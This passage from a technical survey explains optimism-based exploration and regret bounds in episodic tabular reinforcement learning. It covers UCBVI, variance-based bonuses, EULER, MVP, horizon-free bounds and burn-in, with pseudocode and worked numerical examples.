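*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that optimism about models is closely related to optimism about values. For a broad class of plausible sets, searching for the best environment gives the same result as ordinary backward induction with an exploration bonus. The bonus for an action is the largest amount by which any plausible distribution could raise the expected value of the next state. For UCRL2 this is at most the width of the set times the range of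 the values, so it contains a factor of √S. Their regret bounds for such sets all have an extra √S in the worst case, and Neu and Pike-Burke leave open whether model-based methods can remove it.

### An algorithm with a smaller bonus

Azar and colleagues replace the plausible sets with a bonus that has no √S factor. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), adds this bonus directly to the values. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the agent can pool its observations from all steps.

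```
Input: S, A, H, K, rewards r, failure probability δ
T ← HK,  L ← ln(5SAT/δ)
n(s,a) ← 0 and n(s,a,s′) ← 0 for all s, a, s′
Q_h(s,a) ← H for all s, a, h

For each episode k = 1, ..., K:

    V_{H+1}(s) ← 0 for all s
    For h = H, H−1, ..., 1:
        For all s, a with n(s,a) > 0:
            P̂(s′|s,a) ← n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a) for all s′
            bonus ← 7HL / √n(s,a)
            Q_h(s,a) ← min{ Q_h(s,a),  H,
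                  r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) + bonus }
        V_h(s) ← max_a Q_h(s,a) for all s

    For h = 1, ..., H:
        In state s, take the action a with the largest Q_h(s,a)
        Observe s′, then add 1 to n(s,a) and to n(s,a,s′)
```

Before each episode, the agent solves its estimated environment by backward induction, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and adding a bonus to each action's reward. It then acts greedily, without any random choices. An action the agent has never tried keeps the value H, the maximum total reward in an episode. Planning takes about as much computation as solving an environment whose transition probabilities are known.

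The bonus takes its form from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n independent observations is likely to be from its expectation. For values between 0 and H, the typical deviation is of order H/√n. The factor L makes the bonus large enough to cover all states, actions, steps and episodes at once, but it also keeps the bonus large for many visits. In the yardstick environment with a million episodes and δ = 1/100, L is about 25.5, and the agent has to try an action in a given state about 32,000 times before the bonus falls below H = 12. Until then, the action's value is capped at H regardless of the data.

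### Why optimism limits the loss

For a given state and action, and any function V of the next state, let P̂V be the expected value of V under the observed frequencies and PV its expected value under the true probabilities. We omit constants where they do not matter.

The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to V⋆, the true optimal values. The inequality applies even though the agent does not know V⋆, because V⋆ does not depend on the agent's data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error (P̂ − P)V⋆ₕ₊₁ is smaller than the bonus for every state, action and step in every episode.

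It follows that the agent's values are never too low. Belomestny and colleagues write out the argument, which is an induction backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, the agent's values and the true values are both zero. Now suppose that Vₕ₊₁ is at least V⋆ₕ₊₁ in every state. If the cap determines Qₕ, then Qₕ equals H, and no policy can earn more. If the value from an earlier episode determines it, that value was already high enough. In the remaining case,

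Qₕ − Q⋆ₕ = bonus + P̂Vₕ₊₁ − PV⋆ₕ₊₁ ≥ bonus + (P̂ − P)V⋆ₕ₊₁ ≥ 0.

The first inequality uses the assumption about step h + 1, and the second holds because the bonus exceeds the error. Taking the best action in each state gives Vₕ ≥ V⋆ₕ, and the induction continues down to step 1.

The regret of an episode in which the agent plays policy π is V⋆₁ − V₁(π), where V₁(π) is the true value of π in the starting state. Since V₁ is at least V⋆₁,

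V⋆₁ − V₁(π) ≤ V₁ − V₁(π).

The right-hand side no longer contains the optimal policy, only the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of the policy it is about to play. Playing that policy produces the data that reduce the overestimate. Without optimism, the agent's regret could depend on states that only the optimal policy visits, and the agent might never learn anything about those states.

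Let gₕ be the overestimate Vₕ − Vₕ(π) in the state that the agent reaches at step h. The update rule and the Bellman equation for π give

gₕ ≤ bonus + (P̂ − P)V⋆ₕ₊₁ + (P̂ − P)(Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁) + P(Vₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁(π)).

The error in V⋆ is no larger than the bonus. The last term is the expected overestimate at the next step. It differs from the actual overestimate, gₕ₊₁, only by mean-zero noise, which adds up to about H√T over the whole run and does not grow with S or A.

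The term with Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁ is the difficult one. The agent computes Vₕ₊₁ from the same data as P̂, so Vₕ₊₁ may be high at exactly the states that came up too often, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Jaksch and colleagues faced this problem for the entire value function, which can be as large as H, and their L1 bound added a factor of √S. Azar and colleagues separate out V⋆ first, so they face it only for the difference Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁, which shrinks as the agent learns.

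They bound this difference one next state at a time. If a next state has probability p, its observed frequency is off by about √(pL/n). When the expected number of transitions to it, pn, is at least H²L, this error is at most p/H. Together, such states add at most 1/H times the expected overestimate at the next step, Vₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁(π), because Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁ is no larger than that overestimate. Rarer next states add at most about SH²L/n in total. This term still contains a factor of S, but it falls like 1/n, much faster than the bonus.

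Putting the terms together,

gₕ ≤ (1 + 1/H) gₕ₊₁ + 2 × bonus + SH²L/n + noise.

Errors at later steps grow by a factor of 1 + 1/H for each step back to the start of the episode. Over H steps, the total factor is less than e ≈ 2.72. For H = 12 it is 2.61, whereas it would be 4,096 if errors doubled at each step.

So, up to a constant, regret is at most the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus smaller terms. Grouping the steps by state and action gives a bound on this sum. If the agent tries an action N times in a given state, the terms 1/√n for these tries add up to at most 2√N. There are SA combinations of state and action, and their counts add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total is at most 2√(SAT). In the yardstick environment with a million episodes, this is about 31,000 over 12 million steps. The bonuses cannot stay large for long, whichever actions the agent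 chooses, because each try of an uncertain action reduces the uncertainty about it.

Multiplying by HL gives a total bonus of order HL√(SAT) = H^(3/2)L√(SAK). The sum of the 1/n terms over visits grows only logarithmically and contributes about H²S²AL².

### The theorem and its correction

Azar and colleagues state the result with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ 20H^(3/2)L√(SAK) + 250H²S²AL², where L = ln(5HSAT/δ).

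For large K the first term dominates. Ignoring logarithms, it grows with S, A and K just as the lower bound √(H²SAK) does, but is larger by a factor of √H, which is about 3.5 in the yardstick environment. For stage-dependent transitions, Belomestny and colleagues give the rate as √(H³SAT), or H²√(SAK), which is also √H times the lower bound for that case.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, rechecked the proof and found two mistakes in the theorem's statement. As far as they know, the original bound lacks a factor of e. In the original theorem, the first term also dominates from T = HS³A steps, but the correct threshold is H²S³A, as derived in the original paper's appendix. In the yardstick environment, this raises the threshold from 2,000 episodes to 24,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither correction affects how regret grows with K.

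Drago and colleagues also show that a bonus of 2HL/√n is enough, and prove a regret of at most

10eH^(3/2)L√(SAK) + (8/3)eH²S²AL².

The leading constant is about 27, compared with about 54 for the original once the missing factor is included (it was stated as 20). The second constant drops from about 680 to about 7. In theory, the smaller bonuses reduce regret because the agent stops trying actions sooner when it already has good reason to reject them. The paper's simulations with a related bonus also show a reduction.

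Even the improved bound is weak at moderate K. An agent in the yardstick environment cannot lose more than 12 per episode, and with δ = 1/100 the improved bound falls below that trivial limit only after about 240 million episodes. The original bound, with the factor e restored, needs about 4 billion.

The leftover √H arises because the Hoeffding bonus allows for values that vary over the full range from 0 to H at every step. Azar and colleagues removed it in the same paper with a second bonus, which uses the observed variance of the next state's value.

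## How did variance-based bonuses remove the extra horizon factor?

No environment has next-state values that vary between 0 and H at every step, although the simple bonus allows for this. Once an agent reaches a state with value 0, it has no reward left to collect, so the values don't vary for the rest of the episode.

The simple bonus allows for the largest possible variance in the next state's value at every step. With 12 steps, values lie between 0 and 12, so the variance can be up to 36 per step, or 432 in total. The actual total is much smaller in two example environments. In the first, a fair coin decides at every move whether the next state is Heads, which gives a reward of 1, or Tails, which gives none. The values of the two states always differ by 1, so the variance is ¼ per move, or 2.75 over eleven moves. The second is the hard environment from the lower bound, where the move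 from a leaf leads to Good, with value 5, or to Bad, with value 0. That move has a variance of 6.25 and every other move is certain, so the total is also 6.25.

### Variances along an episode

Let σ²ₕ be the variance of the next state's value under a fixed policy, given the agent's state and action at step h. The expected sum of the σ²ₕ over an episode equals the variance of the episode's total reward, by the law of total variance.

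To prove it, let Dₕ = Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − PVₕ₊₁ be the amount by which the next state's value differs from its expectation. The Bellman equation Vₕ(sₕ) = rₕ + PVₕ₊₁ then gives

rₕ = Vₕ(sₕ) − Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) + Dₕ.

In the sum over all steps, each value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

r₁ + … + r_H = V₁(s₁) + D₁ + … + D_H.

For a given starting state, V₁(s₁) is constant. Each Dₕ has mean zero regardless of what happened before step h, so the product of two different D's averages to zero. The variance of the total reward is therefore the sum of the expected squares of the D's, which equals the sum of the expected σ²ₕ.

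The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The variances of the steps in an episode therefore add up to order H², whereas they would add up to order H³ if each of the H steps had a variance of order H².

The equality holds in the Low/High environment. The optimal policy climbs at steps 1 and 2 and waits at step 3 if the agent is still in Low.

| Course of the episode | Probability | Total reward |
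|---|---|---|
| First climb succeeds | ½ | 2 |
| First fails, second succeeds | ¼ | 1 |
| Both fail | ¼ | 0.2 |

The total reward has mean 1.3 and variance 2.26 − 1.69 = 0.57. At step 1, the next state has value 2 or 0.6 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.49. At step 2, if the agent is still in Low, the next state has value 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.16. The agent is still in Low half the time, so step 2 contributes 0.08 on average. Step 3 has no next state. The contributions add up to 0.49 + 0.08 = 0.57, the variance of the total reward. A bonus scaled to H = 3 allows for a variance of 2.25 at each step, or 6.75 in total.

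### The bonus of UCBVI-BF

To use this law, the agent needs a bonus that follows the actual variance. Bernstein's inequality provides one. For n observations with variance σ² and range H, it limits the error of the average to about σ√(L/n) + HL/n, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives H√(L/n). The second version of UCBVI, which Azar and colleagues call UCBVI-BF after Bernstein and Freedman, keeps the backward induction and changes only the bonus:

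bonus = √(8L × Var/n) + 14HL/(3n) + √(8C/n).

Var is the variance of the agent's estimate Vₕ₊₁ under the observed frequencies P̂, and n is the agent's number of tries, as before. The second term is Bernstein's correction for small samples, which falls quickly, like 1/n.

The last term is there because the agent does not know V⋆. The proof of optimism needs a bonus that covers the error in the estimated mean of V⋆ at the next state, and this error depends on the variance of V⋆. The agent can only compute the variance of its own value estimates, which may be smaller. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states with true values 12 and 0. If the agent has not yet learned that the second state has value 0 and assigns 12 to both, it computes a variance of 0, while the true variance is 36.

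C makes up for the possible shortfall. It is the average, under P̂, of

min(100²H³S²AL²/m(s′), H²),

where m(s′) is the number of episodes in which the agent has been in s′ at step h + 1. The fraction is the square of a bound on how far the estimate for s′ can exceed its true value. Azar and colleagues obtain that bound from a regret bound for s′ alone. The agent's estimates never rise from one episode to the next, so the current overestimate is at most the average of the past ones, which is the accumulated overestimate divided by m(s′).

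In the yardstick environment with L = 25.5, the fraction falls below H² only after the agent has been in s′ at that step about 16 billion times. Until then, C equals 144 and the last term is 34/√n. For a leaf of the hard environment, the first term is about 36/√n once the agent's value estimates are nearly right. The two terms add up to about a thirtieth of the simple bonus, 7HL/√n = 2,142/√n. Most of that improvement comes from smaller constants and from having L under the square root. In any realistic run, part of the bonus still grows in proportion to H.

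### From variances to regret

As with the simple bonus, regret is at most of the order of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus smaller terms. The main part of the sum is now Σ √(σ²/n), taken over all T steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ √(σ²/n) ≤ √(Σ σ²) × √(Σ 1/n).

The first sum is at most of order H² per episode, or H²K over K episodes. In the second sum, each state-action pair contributes 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows logarithmically, so the total is about SA times a logarithm. If transitions depend on the stage, the agent has to keep a separate count for each step, so HSA replaces SA.

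| Bonus | Transitions | Σ σ² | Σ 1/n, without logarithms | Regret rate | For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to H | Stage-independent | H³K | SA | √(H³SAK) | 186√K |
| Variance-based | Stage-independent | H²K | SA | H√(SAK) | 54√K |
| Scaled to H | Stage-dependent | H³K | HSA | H²√(SAK) | 644√K |
| Variance-based | Stage-dependent | H²K | HSA | √(H³SAK) | 186√K |

Both variance-based rates agree with the lower bounds for their type of transitions.

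One gap in the argument remains. The law of total variance concerns the true values of the policy that the agent plays, but the bonus contains the variance of the agent's overestimates. Azar and colleagues show that the difference between the two is small when the overestimates are small, and the overestimates are what the proof is trying to bound in the first place. If U stands for the bound on regret, the argument leads, without constants, to

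U ≤ L√((H²K + H²U) × SA).

U appears on both sides, but on the right it is under the square root, so it stays bounded. Solving for U shows that it is at most of order HL√(SAK) + H²SAL².

Their theorem covers stage-independent transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL), where L = ln(5HSAT/δ).

The last term is the same noise term as in the proof for the simple bonus. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first term dominates once T ≥ H³S³A, provided SA ≥ H. This was the first upper bound to match √(HSAT), and it settled a disagreement about the true rate, which some earlier work had suggested was H√(SAT).

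Many later algorithms use what *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) calls the "Bernstein trick". These algorithms differ mainly in how they handle the unknown variance of V⋆.

### EULER measures its own uncertainty

UCBVI-BF corrects for the unknown variance with a worst-case formula. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) introduces EULER (Episodic Upper Lower Exploration in Reinforcement learning), an algorithm that measures the necessary correction instead. Like UCBVI, it keeps an upper estimate of V⋆ and acts on it. It also keeps a lower estimate, which it computes by the same backward induction but with the bonuses subtracted.

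Its bonus again starts with the variance of the upper estimate and a term of order H/n. It replaces C with the root mean square, under P̂, of the gap between the upper and lower estimates at the next state. This is enough because V⋆ lies between the two estimates, and the standard deviations of two functions differ by at most the root mean square of their difference.

In the earlier example, an action leads to two equally likely states with true values 12 and 0. If the agent knows the first value but nothing about the second, its upper and lower estimates for the second are 12 and 0. The correction is the root mean square gap between the estimates, √(½ × 144) ≈ 8.5, which is more than the missing standard deviation of 6. Once the agent knows the second value to within 0.1, the correction falls to about 0.07.

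Zanette and Brunskill bound EULER's regret for stage-independent transitions in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. One contains the largest variance of a single step, 𝒱, which includes the variance of the reward if rewards are random. The other contains G, the largest total reward that an episode can yield:

√(𝒱SAT) or G√(SAK), plus S^(3/2)AH²(√S + √H) in either case, up to logarithms.

Since G is at most H, the worst-case bound is H√(SAK), the same leading rate as for UCBVI-BF. The agent doesn't need to know 𝒱 or G, and its bound is lower when either is small. Planning takes about as much computation as in UCBVI.

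### Are long horizons harder?

EULER's second bound bears on the older question of whether long horizons make learning itself harder. Under the usual convention, longer episodes offer more reward, so regret has to grow with H for that reason alone. Separating the two effects requires limiting the total reward of an episode to 1, whatever its length.

The natural comparison is the contextual bandit, an MDP with H = 1, in which the agent sees a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It amounts to S separate bandits that share K rounds. If each gets K/S rounds, the regret is S × √(AK/S) = √(SAK).

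Upper bounds known in 2018 suggested that the horizon hardly mattered, but they rested on assumptions that might have hidden the difficulty. The usual one was that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which rules out environments such as the chain of 12 correct actions with one reward of 1 at the end. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon once such assumptions are dropped. They conjectured a regret of at least √(HSAK), according to *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020).

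The law of total variance is evidence against the conjecture for stage-independent transitions. If the total reward is at most 1, so is its variance, and Σ σ² is at most K for any horizon. Setting G = 1 in EULER's bound gives a leading term of √(SAK), but H remains in the other term. With 10 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 10,000, that term is about 650 billion before constants and logarithms. Regret can never exceed K here, so the bound is vacuous unless K is larger than that. Zhang and colleagues point out that control problems often have a horizon longer than the number of episodes, and such bounds are vacuous in that setting.

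Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm that needs about S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes, times logarithmic factors including log H, to find a policy within ε of the optimum. The algorithm covers the set of possible optimal policies with a finite grid and uses the collected data to simulate every policy on the grid. Its running time is exponential because the grid contains so many policies.

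Zhang and colleagues achieved logarithmic dependence on H with an efficient algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). Its bonus has no correction for the unknown variance of V⋆:

bonus = c₁√(Var × ι/n) + c₂√(r̂ι/n) + c₃ι/n,

where ι is a logarithmic factor, r̂ is the estimated reward and the middle term covers the error in it. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are about 51, 2.8 and 60.

The two states with values 12 and 0 show why MVP doesn't need the correction. Scaled to a total reward of 1, their values are 1 and 0. If an agent overestimates the second state's value as 1, it computes a variance of 0 instead of ¼, so its bonus is too small. But the same mistake raises the average next-state value from ½ to 1, and this increase exceeds the shortfall in the bonus unless n is very small.

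With the right constants, this holds in general. Suppose the estimate for one next state s′ rises by a small amount d. The average then rises by P̂(s′)d. The standard deviation σ may fall, but by no more than P̂(s′)d/σ, because no value lies more than 1 below the average. If the variance term is cσ√(ι/n), the rise in the average is at least as large as the fall in this term whenever σ ≥ c√(ι/n). For smaller σ, the variance term is below c²ι/n, and a last term of that size can replace it. So a higher estimate at step h + 1 never lowers the estimate at step h. Since the bonus is large enough when the agent's estimates equal V⋆, it is also large enough when they are higher, and optimism carries over from each step to the one before.

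Earlier corrections left a factor of H in the bound because errors add up over H steps. To keep the total error below ε, the agent's estimates had to be within about ε/H of V⋆, which requires a number of episodes that grows at least linearly with H.

Zhang and colleagues also needed to bound the variances of the agent's own estimates without loosening the bound at each step. They bound the sum of the variances of V by the square root of the corresponding sum for V², plus terms related to regret. They then bound the sum for V² in the same way using V⁴, and so on. Each sum is initially at most H, and taking repeated square roots reduces this bound to a power of log H.

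With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MVP is at most of order (√(SAK) + S²A) times powers of log(SAHK/δ). For a million episodes in the yardstick environment and δ = 1/100, the leading term in the proof grows by a factor of about 1.8 when the horizon rises from 12 to 12 million, compared with a factor of 1,000 under the conjecture.

This holds only for stage-independent transitions. With stage-dependent transitions, the extra √H factor remains and the rate is √(HSAK), as conjectured, so learning is harder when the horizon is long.

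### Removing the last logarithm

A factor of log H makes the bound useless when the horizon is exponentially long. If H = 2^K, for example, log₂ H equals K, which is the largest possible regret. Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that the number of episodes needed does not have to depend on H, though their guarantee is exponential in S. In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) then gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order √(S⁹A³K), up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ.

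One source of log H is the sum Σ 1/n = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which can have up to KH terms because an agent can visit the same state up to H times in each of K episodes. The total depends on the ratio of the final observation count to the initial one, so it stays small if the agent already has many observations when the sum begins. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an exploration stage. In each episode of this stage, the agent first goes to a particular state and then collects as many observations there as it can. With enough observations, the ratio no longer depends on H.

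In 2026, Du and colleagues reduced the leading term to √(SAK) by removing another source of dependence on H. The observed frequencies have to be accurate for all the value functions V⋆₂, …, V⋆_H at once, and covering H functions normally adds a factor of log H. But with stage-independent transitions and nonnegative rewards, the optimal value of a state cannot rise as the episode goes on. If values are rounded down to multiples of 0.01, each state's value can drop at most 100 times, so ten states allow at most 1,001 different rounded value functions, however long the episode is. Rounding can increase the variance when the values are close together, so the algorithm rounds only those far from their average.

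The total regret is √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on H. The table compares the corresponding numbers of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimum when the total reward is at most 1.

| Result | Episodes, without constants and logarithms | For S = 10, A = 2, ε = 0.1 | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 1.6 billion | Logarithmic |
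| Zhang and colleagues, MVP | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 4,000 | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 800 billion | None |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 8 billion | None |

For an environment of this size, complete independence from H matters only in theory. The additive term in MVP's regret is about S²A log H, or 200 log H, which reaches S⁸A³ = 800 million only when log H is 4 million. Du and colleagues regard the size of the S⁸A³ term as the main open question. If the term could be removed entirely, learning in a tabular MDP with stage-independent transitions would be no harder than in a contextual bandit. A lower bound that grows faster than SA would prove that the two differ, at least in short runs.

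The question is also open for some environments too large for a table. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found a computationally efficient algorithm with horizon-free regret for stage-independent linear MDPs.

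## How many episodes pass before the optimal rate applies?

Without constants and logarithms, the regret bound for UCBVI-BF is

√(H²SAK) + H²S²A.

The term H²S²A does not grow with K, so it hardly matters in a very long run, but it can be most of the bound in a shorter one. In the yardstick environment it is 28,800, and √(H²SAK) does not reach that size until K = H²S³A = 288,000 episodes, or H³S³A = 3,456,000 steps. The episodes before this point are called the burn-in.

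| Episodes K | Largest possible regret HK | Optimal rate √(H²SAK) | UCBVI-BF's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,697 | 30,497 |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 5,367 | 34,167 |
| 288,000 | 3,456,000 | 28,800 | 57,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 120,000,000 | 169,706 | 198,506 |

For about the first 2,600 episodes, the bound exceeds HK, so it guarantees nothing. At 10,000 episodes it is still more than six times the optimal rate. With the constants and logarithms that Azar and colleagues state, and δ = 1/100, the two terms become equal only after about 3.7 trillion episodes.

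### The burn-in of model-based algorithms

In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared earlier algorithms for stage-dependent transitions and presented the first one without a burn-in. In this setting UCBVI's extra term is H³S²A, and its threshold is H³S³A episodes. In the yardstick environment that is 3,456,000 episodes, whereas the earlier figure of 3,456,000 counted steps. ORLC, an algorithm from 2019, also certifies how good each policy is before playing it.

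| Algorithm | Term added to √(H³SAK) | Optimal rate from K = | For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 3.5 million |
| ORLC (2019) | S²AH⁴ | S³AH⁵ | 498 million |
| EULER (2019) | S^(3/2)AH³(√S + √H) | S²AH³(√S + √H)² | 15 million |
| MVP, original (2020) | S²AH² | S³AH | 24,000 |
| MVP, modified (2023) | none | 1 | 1 |

(For EULER, Zhang and colleagues print the last factor of the threshold without the square, which would give 2.3 million. The square follows from the added term.)

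The original MVP has a fairly short burn-in here because the environment has only ten states. With 1,000 states, it would need 24 billion episodes to reach the optimal rate, while the lower bound would allow that rate from HSA = 24,000 episodes. The best variant of Q-learning avoided the factor S³ but needed SAH⁵ episodes.

Burn-in matters most when a rough solution is enough. To find a policy within ε of the optimum, UCBVI needs about H³SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, where the second term is the burn-in. For ε = 1 that is 34,560 + 345,600, so most of the episodes are burn-in. For ε = 0.01 it is 346 million + 35 million, and burn-in adds only about 10% to the first term.

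All of these thresholds come from upper bounds. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that UCBVI itself needs such a long burn-in, which may be an artefact of the proofs.

### Where the S² comes from

Azar and colleagues split the error (P̂ − P)V, where V is the agent's value estimate, into (P̂ − P)V⋆, where V⋆ is a fixed function, and the remainder (P̂ − P)(V − V⋆), whose two factors depend on the same data. Since V − V⋆ could be almost any function of the next state, the bound on the remainder has to hold for all such functions at once.

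One way to achieve this is a union bound. The probability that at least one of N inequalities fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so a guarantee for all N replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). Suppose we round values to whole numbers from 0 to 12. Ten states then allow 13¹⁰ ≈ 138 billion value functions, and the logarithm of that number is 10 × ln 13 ≈ 26. It grows in proportion to S. The proof pays this price for each combination of state, action and step, and there are HSA of them, which leads to S². (Azar and colleagues bound the error for each next state instead, with the same effect.)

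Early in the run, most of the agent's value estimates are still close to H, so V − V⋆ is large and the factor S adds a lot to the regret bound.

Zhang and colleagues keep V in the error term and examine how V depends on P̂. With stage-dependent transitions, P̂ₕ uses only observations from step h, while backward induction computes Vₕ₊₁ from observations at later steps. Outcomes at step h affect Vₕ₊₁ only through the number of times the agent visits each state afterwards. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability and the first three tries all lead to X. The agent then estimates the probability of X as 1 and still assigns Y the maximum value because it has never visited Y.

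We can separate the two effects by imagining a deck of K cards for every combination of state, action and step. Each card shows a random next state, and the agent turns over the top card whenever it tries that action in that state at that step. This doesn't change how the agent learns. We then fix a complete history of visit counts, which need not be the one that occurs. With these counts fixed, P̂ₕ depends only on the cards for step h and Vₕ₊₁ only on the cards for later steps, so the two are independent and the usual inequalities apply.

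The actual history depends on the cards, so the proof needs a union bound over all possible histories. The agent takes one of 20 state-action pairs at each of an episode's 12 steps, so 2²⁰ episodes (about a million) allow up to 20^(12 × 2²⁰) histories. The logarithm of that number is about 38 million, which is too large for a useful bound for UCBVI.

### Updating only when a count doubles

The modified MVP reduces the number of histories by updating its estimates rarely. In this version the agent knows the rewards:

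```
Input: S, A, H, K, rewards r, failure probability δ
total(s,a,h) ← 0 and batch(s,a,h,s′) ← 0 for all s, a, h, s′
Q_h(s,a) ← H for all s, a, h

For each episode k = 1, ..., K:

    changed ← false
    For h = 1, ..., H:
        In state s, take the action a with the largest Q_h(s,a)
        Observe s′, then add 1 to total(s,a,h) and to batch(s,a,h,s′)

        If total(s,a,h) is a power of 2:
            n(s,a,h) ← Σ_s′ batch(s,a,h,s′)
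            P̂_h(s′|s,a) ← batch(s,a,h,s′) / n(s,a,h) for all s′
            batch(s,a,h,s′) ← 0 for all s′
            changed ← true

    If changed:
        Recompute all Q_h(s,a) by backward induction,
        using P̂, n and the MVP bonus, with H as the cap
```

The agent updates its estimate for an action after the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th try, and so on. The original MVP used the same schedule but based each update on all observations. The modified version uses only those since the previous update, so after the 8th try it relies on tries 5 to 8. It keeps that estimate until the 16th try, by which time it is ignoring almost three quarters of its data. This affects the regret only by a constant factor, and each estimate now comes from a separate batch of observations.

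In 2²⁰ episodes, a count can reach at most 21 powers of 2, so with 240 counts the agent recomputes its policy at most 5,040 times. UCBVI recomputes its policy before every episode. Chen and colleagues consider fewer updates a practical advantage where changing the policy is expensive.

The proof no longer has to follow every visit. It only needs what Zhang and colleagues call a profile, which records how many times each estimate has changed by each episode. A profile is determined by at most about HSA log₂K changes, each with its own episode and its own combination of state, action and step. There are therefore at most

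(4HSAK)^(HSA log₂K + 1)

profiles. For 2²⁰ episodes in the yardstick environment, the logarithm of this number is about 100,000, compared with 38 million for the full histories.

The S² disappears because a single union bound over profiles covers the sum of the errors for all 240 combinations. The 100,000 that this union bound adds is therefore shared among them, at about 415 each. Covering the value functions adds only 26, so the method gains nothing in so small an environment. But the amount per combination grows only logarithmically with S. With 1,000 states it would be about 507, compared with about 2,565 for covering the value functions.

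Adding up the errors over the run gives, without logarithms, at most

√(HSA × Σσ²) + H²SA,

where Σσ² is the sum of the variances of the next state's value along the agent's path. The law of total variance limits this sum to order H²K once the overestimates are under control, and the main term becomes √(H³SAK). The leftover H²SA does not cause a burn-in. At K = HSA, or 240 episodes, H²SA, √(H³SAK) and HK are all equal to 2,880. In shorter runs the trivial bound HK is the smallest of the three, and in longer runs √(H³SAK) exceeds the leftover.

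### A bound for every number of episodes

The theorem holds for every K ≥ 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant,

Regret(K) ≤ min{√(H³SAK × log⁵(HSAK/δ)), HK}.

About H³SA/ε² episodes, times logarithmic factors, are therefore enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum, for any ε up to H. Zhang and colleagues note that this number could not be improved even with a simulator that let the agent sample any action in any state. So in the worst case, having to reach a state before learning about it increases the number of episodes needed by at most logarithmic factors.

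No algorithm can achieve regret substantially below HK in a short run, even if all transitions are deterministic. Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of S/2 separate chains like the one with the states On-track and Lost, except that every correct action gives a reward of 1. Every episode starts on track in a random chain, and the optimal policy earns H.

The yardstick version has five chains of 12 steps, so the agent must find 60 correct actions. In its first episode in a chain, it guesses at every step and earns about 1 out of 12 on average. A wrong guess reveals the correct action for only one step, and the agent can't try the next step until another episode in the same chain. With more actions, each step takes more guesses. In general, learning enough of the chains takes on the order of HSA episodes, and until then the agent loses a fixed fraction of H per episode. The constant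 can be small. With two actions, the agent needs about 30 failed episodes on average to learn all 60 correct actions.

### The price in logarithms

According to Zamir and colleagues, the leading term of the regret bound contains (log K)² under the square root for the original MVP and (log K)⁵ for the modified version. For a million episodes, taking the square root gives factors of about 14 and 710 on the rate. The newer bound is better only if S is large enough that removing the S² term outweighs the additional logarithms.

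The constants are also large. The proof uses the trivial bound HK until K reaches HSA × 4000 (log₂K)³ log(3HSA) log(1/δ′), where δ′ = δ/(200H²SAK²). In the yardstick environment with δ = 1/100, this threshold is about 48 trillion episodes. The theorem shows how minimax regret grows with S, A, H and K over the whole range, but it can't be used to estimate regret usefully in a run of realistic length.

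The regret bound for Zamir and colleagues' algorithm has no logarithms in its leading term, but it also has a term of H³S²A(log K)², so this algorithm needs a burn-in too. They list reducing this term as future work.

### Changing action sets and open cases

The method also works when the available actions change between episodes, for example because a robot arm's joint has failed or a shop has run out of a product. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent sees the available actions for every state and step before the episode starts. Regret compares the agent's policy with the best policy limited to those actions. The regret bound of an earlier algorithm for this problem had an extra term of S²AH⁴, which means a burn-in of 498 million episodes in the yardstick environment.

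Chen and Zhang's agent plans anew before each episode, using the actions currently available, but still updates its transition estimates only when a count doubles. Their bound is

min{√(H³SAK × log L), HK},

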